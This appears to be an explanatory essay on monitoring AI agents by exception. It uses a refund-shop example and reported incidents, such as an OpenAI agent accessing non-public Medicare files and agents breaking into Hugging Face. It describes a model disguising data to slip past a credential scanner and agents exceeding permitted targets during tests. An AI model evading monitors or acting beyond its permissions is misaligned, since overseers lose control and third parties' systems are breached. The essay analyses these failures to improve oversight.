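In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It also left a small test file on the Medicare site's server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

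| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the site, 19 June | OpenAI's security team has documented it, 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI has documented it | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 10 September | 29 days |
| OpenAI sends the email | The agency's staff first see it, 11 September | About 36 hours |
| OpenAI sends the email | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials hear of it | 9 days |

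Neither OpenAI nor the Australian side had seen an alarm, and both wrongly took that as a good sign. OpenAI found the breach by searching old records. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times) reports that the company was reviewing training incidents after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the government's investigation would ask why the Australian side had missed the breach. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

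Better detection would not have prevented the next 29 days of delay. Kwon said the company wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. It then wrote to the agency's public tip address, which staff checked once a day. A rule about whom to call and how soon would have saved more time than a faster reply from the agency.

Australia plans to require AI companies to report when a model acts out of control. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that in November the government accepted the recommendations of an urgent review, including this one. The government's statement didn't set a deadline or define "out of control", so companies don't yet know exactly when they must report.

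OpenAI found more incidents once it started looking. By October it had confirmed access to data on at least five Australian government websites and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of unintended actions by its agents.

### Harms that no rule names

A trigger can't protect a boundary that its designers never wrote down. The UK AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI's models were supposed to attack only a simulated network. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet, and that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use it. The agents had to infer a boundary that the institute's staff already knew. The institute identifies the missing instruction as a possible contributing cause.

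In the shop, the harm could come from an action that the rules explicitly allow, such as replying to customers without asking a human first. Suppose a customer asks how long her toaster is covered, and the agent promises a free replacement at any time in the next ten years. It then makes the same promise to 400 other customers. No trigger fires, because no money leaves the shop and every message goes to the right address. If 100 of those customers later claim an $80 replacement, the shop loses $8,000.

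A rule explicitly allowed replies, so blocking every action not covered by a rule wouldn't have helped. The shop can add a rule about warranties once it discovers the promises, but that won't cover the next harm nobody thought of.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Rules about single actions also miss harm that builds up over several steps. Suppose a man wants to find his former wife, who has moved. He still has access to the email account listed on her old orders. On Monday he asks the refund agent which town a parcel went to. On Tuesday he asks which street, saying he "wants to check for a typing error", and on Wednesday he asks whether the driver left it at number 14 or 16. Customers ask questions like these about their own parcels, but together the answers give him her address.

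The shop can add up refunds and stop at $10,000. Information has no obvious unit to add up, so a limit on the total is harder to write. The shop could limit how many address details it gives out per order, but such a rule covers only the kinds of information someone has thought to count.

OpenAI's long-running model disguised what it was sending to get past a security scanner, and wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing so. The scanner let the disguised version through, but a person reading the whole conversation would probably have stopped the model.

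### Rules that measure a stand-in

That scanner also illustrates the risk of a rule that measures something that usually accompanies the harm instead of the harm itself. It looked for text that resembled a login credential in order to catch unauthorized use of credentials. The disguise changed the text but not how the model used it. A capable agent may also learn to avoid a known trigger.

People also get around proxy measures. Suppose the shop limits each customer account to three refunds a month, because people who claim often are more likely to be cheating. A thief opens 20 accounts and claims one $180 refund on each, taking $3,600 without reaching the limit on any of them. The average number of refunds per account may even fall, so the manager's monthly chart could look better.

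The shop still needs indirect measures of fraud, because software can count accounts but can't directly observe dishonesty. A good result is evidence only about what the rule measures, so the shop should check separately whether fraud losses have fallen.

### Tests that reach real systems

A rule can also fail because the system misidentifies where it is acting. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. Information Age attributes the break-ins to misaligned agents, meaning agents that took actions their users did not intend.

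A cybersecurity evaluation has to let the agent attack something, so a rule against all attacks would make the test useless. Permission to attack is harmless as long as every target is a dummy. But if a configuration mistake makes a real company reachable, the permission also covers attacks on that company. A trigger that relies on a settings file to identify tests won't fire, because the run is still labeled "test" there.

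The shop could make this mistake with a practice copy of its refund system. Its programmers turn off the approval gates in the copy so they can run thousands of invented refunds overnight. If someone accidentally connects the copy to the live payment service, real customers get the money. The invented refunds may all follow the shop's policy, so a monitor that checks them against that policy would find nothing wrong.

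### Warnings that nobody reads

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent staff 97 emails about an error before the stock market opened. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the incident in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. When trading began, the system sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

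The emails had started at about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived. The commission called them a potential opportunity to find and fix the problem in time.

The emails named a disabled function, but a reader would have had to work out why that mattered, and nobody had the job of doing so. Similarly, a shop's payment program might record "duplicate reference" 97 times in a log that only its programmer knows about.

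Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation when the agents broke in, and that the company didn't know about the break-in until a week later. OpenAI admits in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that, judging by later tests, the safeguards OpenAI already used for customers would have prevented the break-in. If the company's own assessment is right, it had effective safeguards but didn't use them in the evaluation, where its agents were attempting the riskiest work.

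### A person called too late

A warning can reach the right person and still be useless. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives the timing:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
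|---|---|
| 5.6 | The sensors first detected the woman |
| 1.2 | The software recognised that a collision was imminent |
| 0.2 | A warning sounded for the operator |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The software spent most of the available time classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. It never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. After detecting the danger, it delayed hard braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

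The safety board found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Both findings are about an operator watching for danger herself. An operator who relied on the warning would have had only 0.2 seconds, which is too little for anyone to react.

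As with spending limits, a system that waits for certainty before alerting a person uses up the time that person needs to respond. Uber's design relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the software alerted her when she had almost no time left to act. A reviewer has much the same problem if a refund system sends her a doubtful payment one minute before it goes out.

### Which remedy fits which failure?

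These failures need different remedies, because a louder alarm doesn't help with a harm that no rule covers, and a better list of harms doesn't help if nobody reads the warnings.

| Failure | Main remedy | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| No rule names the harm | Random checks of cases that fired nothing | Staff reread a few of the day's refunds and replies |
| Harmless steps add up | Monitoring of the whole sequence | A model reads everything that one customer has asked |
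| The rule measures a stand-in | A limit on the total | The $10,000 limit counts money, however many accounts there are |
| A test reaches real systems | Narrow permissions | The practice copy has no password for live payments |
| Nobody reads the warning | Required signs of life | Payments stop if nobody acknowledges an alarm |
| The person hears too late | A limit that holds with nobody watching | The payment service refuses to go past $10,000 |

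### Checking cases that fired nothing

The chance that random checks find an unforeseen harm depends on how many cases staff read. Suppose the agent pays 120 refunds a day without review, and staff later check five of them at random. If 1% of the unreviewed refunds share a fault nobody suspects, the chance that staff find at least one in 30 days is 1 - 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%, assuming they always recognise the fault. If they recognise it 60% of the time, the chance falls to about 59%.

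These checks are poor at catching a single disaster. Each refund has about a 4% chance of being selected, so staff would probably not have read the refund for the heater that hurt a child. The shop can select more of the cases where a mistake could injure someone, as long as every case still has some chance of being selected. If staff reread 10% of electrical refunds and 2% of the rest, each fault they find in the first group represents about 10 faults, and each one in the second represents about 50. The shop needs those weights to estimate its overall error rate.

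The reviewer also needs an open question, because asking whether the refund broke a rule would only repeat the software's check. A reviewer who is asked "Would you be happy for the customer's lawyer to read this?" might notice the ten-year toaster promise, but only if the sample includes replies as well as payments.

OpenAI's search of old records checked cases that had set off no trigger, and it covered far more than a random sample would. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports that by August the company had used AI to scan more than 7 billion logs. The investigation had taken 3 million hours on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, at an estimated cost of $4 million to $15 million. By October the review was costing more than $500,000 a day.

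A small sample would have taken much less work but could easily have missed the incidents. If 1,000 runs in a billion were bad, a random sample of a million would contain one on average. To find faults that rare, a company needs software that searches every run, but like any other trigger, the software finds only what it can recognise. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites, which is reassuring if its search would have recognised one.

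### Watching the whole sequence

After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. When the monitor pauses a session, the user can review the actions and let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better, because it had found that its models remembered them less well during long tasks.

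OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved before. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that it judged all the missed ones to be of low severity, but it gives no numbers. The model may also have behaved differently in the replay, so the before-and-after comparison is not exact.

One of the misses should be rated as more severe. The model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on that machine, and the command did no harm because it timed out. A safety test should count what would have happened if the command had worked. Otherwise a monitor can get a good score because a harmful command it missed happened to fail.

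Long tasks also give a monitor more chances to interrupt for no reason. If it raises false alarms independently on 0.1% of steps, a 1,000-step task has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The monitor's verdicts on successive steps are probably similar, which would lower that figure. Even so, OpenAI warns users of GPT-6 Astra that its safety checks may sometimes pause legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

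Rereading the full history after each step also takes a lot of compute. Over 1,000 steps, the monitor would read about 500,000 steps in total. Reading the full history only after every 50th step cuts this to 10,500, but the agent can then take up to 49 more steps before the monitor notices a problem. A monitor could read summaries instead, but it would miss whatever they left out. Monitoring is easier for the shop because most refund cases take only a few steps. It could have a model read each customer's whole history before every reply that contains an address.

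OpenAI wrote in July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it restored access several weeks earlier. This is another record with no serious incidents, and its value as evidence depends on what the monitor would have noticed. OpenAI says it wants future models never to trigger its production monitoring. If that happens, the company will need another way to check whether the model is behaving well or the monitor has stopped working.

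### Signs of life

The usual solution is to have the monitor signal regularly that it is working. Some trains have a *dead man's handle*, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go. Similarly, the shop's payment service could require a signal from the monitoring program every five minutes and hold all payments if one fails to arrive. Without this check, a crash could go unnoticed because the empty screen would look as if there were no problems to report.

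A regular signal shows only that the monitor is running. The shop could test whether it still detects bad refunds by sending it a known bad one every morning and holding payments until the expected alarm arrives. If the monitor breaks just after the morning test, the shop won't know for almost a day, so it still needs the $10,000 limit.

People also have to confirm that they have seen an alarm. Knight's computers sent 97 emails successfully, so a check on the email system would have found nothing wrong. If Knight had required someone to acknowledge the first one within 20 minutes, and blocked trading until they did, the emails might have prevented the loss. The shop should require this only for a few serious alarms. Staff who have to acknowledge every message will soon click without reading, for the same reasons that they approve prompts without reading them.

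OpenAI says it has since added an alarm that sounds when a model in testing uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. According to Kwon, this let the company tell the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for Medicare. That is a big improvement in a single case, but the alarm alerts people to a breach that has already happened.

### Limits that need nobody

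Narrow permissions and hard limits work even if every monitor is wrong. If a test copy of a refund system doesn't have the password for the live payment system, it can't pay real customers, even if its settings wrongly identify it as the live version.

It can be hard to know how narrowly to restrict an agent. A list of approved websites might not have kept OpenAI's agent away from Medicare, because a site with Medicare statistics is an obvious place to research medical spending. The agent would have needed a limit on what it could do there, such as only reading published pages, and something outside the agent to enforce that limit.

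According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order, the Knight account that collected the unexpected trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked the limit to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. Staff could watch the positions on a screen, but it didn't show the limits or send automatic alerts. While trying to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. By the time they stopped the system, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

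A limit in the payment service would have stopped such a fault without anyone having to diagnose it. In the shop, the limit caps refunds at $10,000 a day, even if every other rule fails and nobody is awake. It doesn't help with the toaster promises or the former wife's address, because neither involves a payment.

### Why not review everything?

Oversight by exception can fail in many ways, but having a person approve each action also fails, and usually takes more work.

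Suppose 4 of the day's 125 refunds are wrong, and the triggers flag 20 refunds, including 3 of the 4. If reviewers read carefully and catch 80% of the mistakes among those 20, they will stop an average of 2.4 wrong refunds a day. If the same staff had to approve all 125 in the same hours, they would have about a sixth of the time for each. If their catch rate then fell to 15%, close to the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, they would stop only 0.6 a day.

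In this example, reviewing exceptions is better as long as the triggers flag more than 19% of the wrong refunds (15% divided by 80%). That share is low enough that even triggers with many false alarms can exceed it.

The shop could hire more staff and review all 125 carefully. The 105 extra reviews would cost $420 a day and stop 0.8 more wrong refunds on average, saving $64. They would be worth it only if they also caught something much worse than a wrong refund, such as a dangerous heater. A targeted rule for injuries and a few random checks would be a cheaper way to look for such dangers.

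The calculation changes for rare actions that could do enormous damage. Reviewing all ten of a year's record deletions costs only $40.

At the other extreme, reviewing everything isn't possible. A person reading one log a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 58,000 years to read the 7 billion logs that OpenAI scanned. Nobody could have approved Knight's orders one by one either, since the system sent millions of them in 45 minutes, but software could have stopped them at $2 million.
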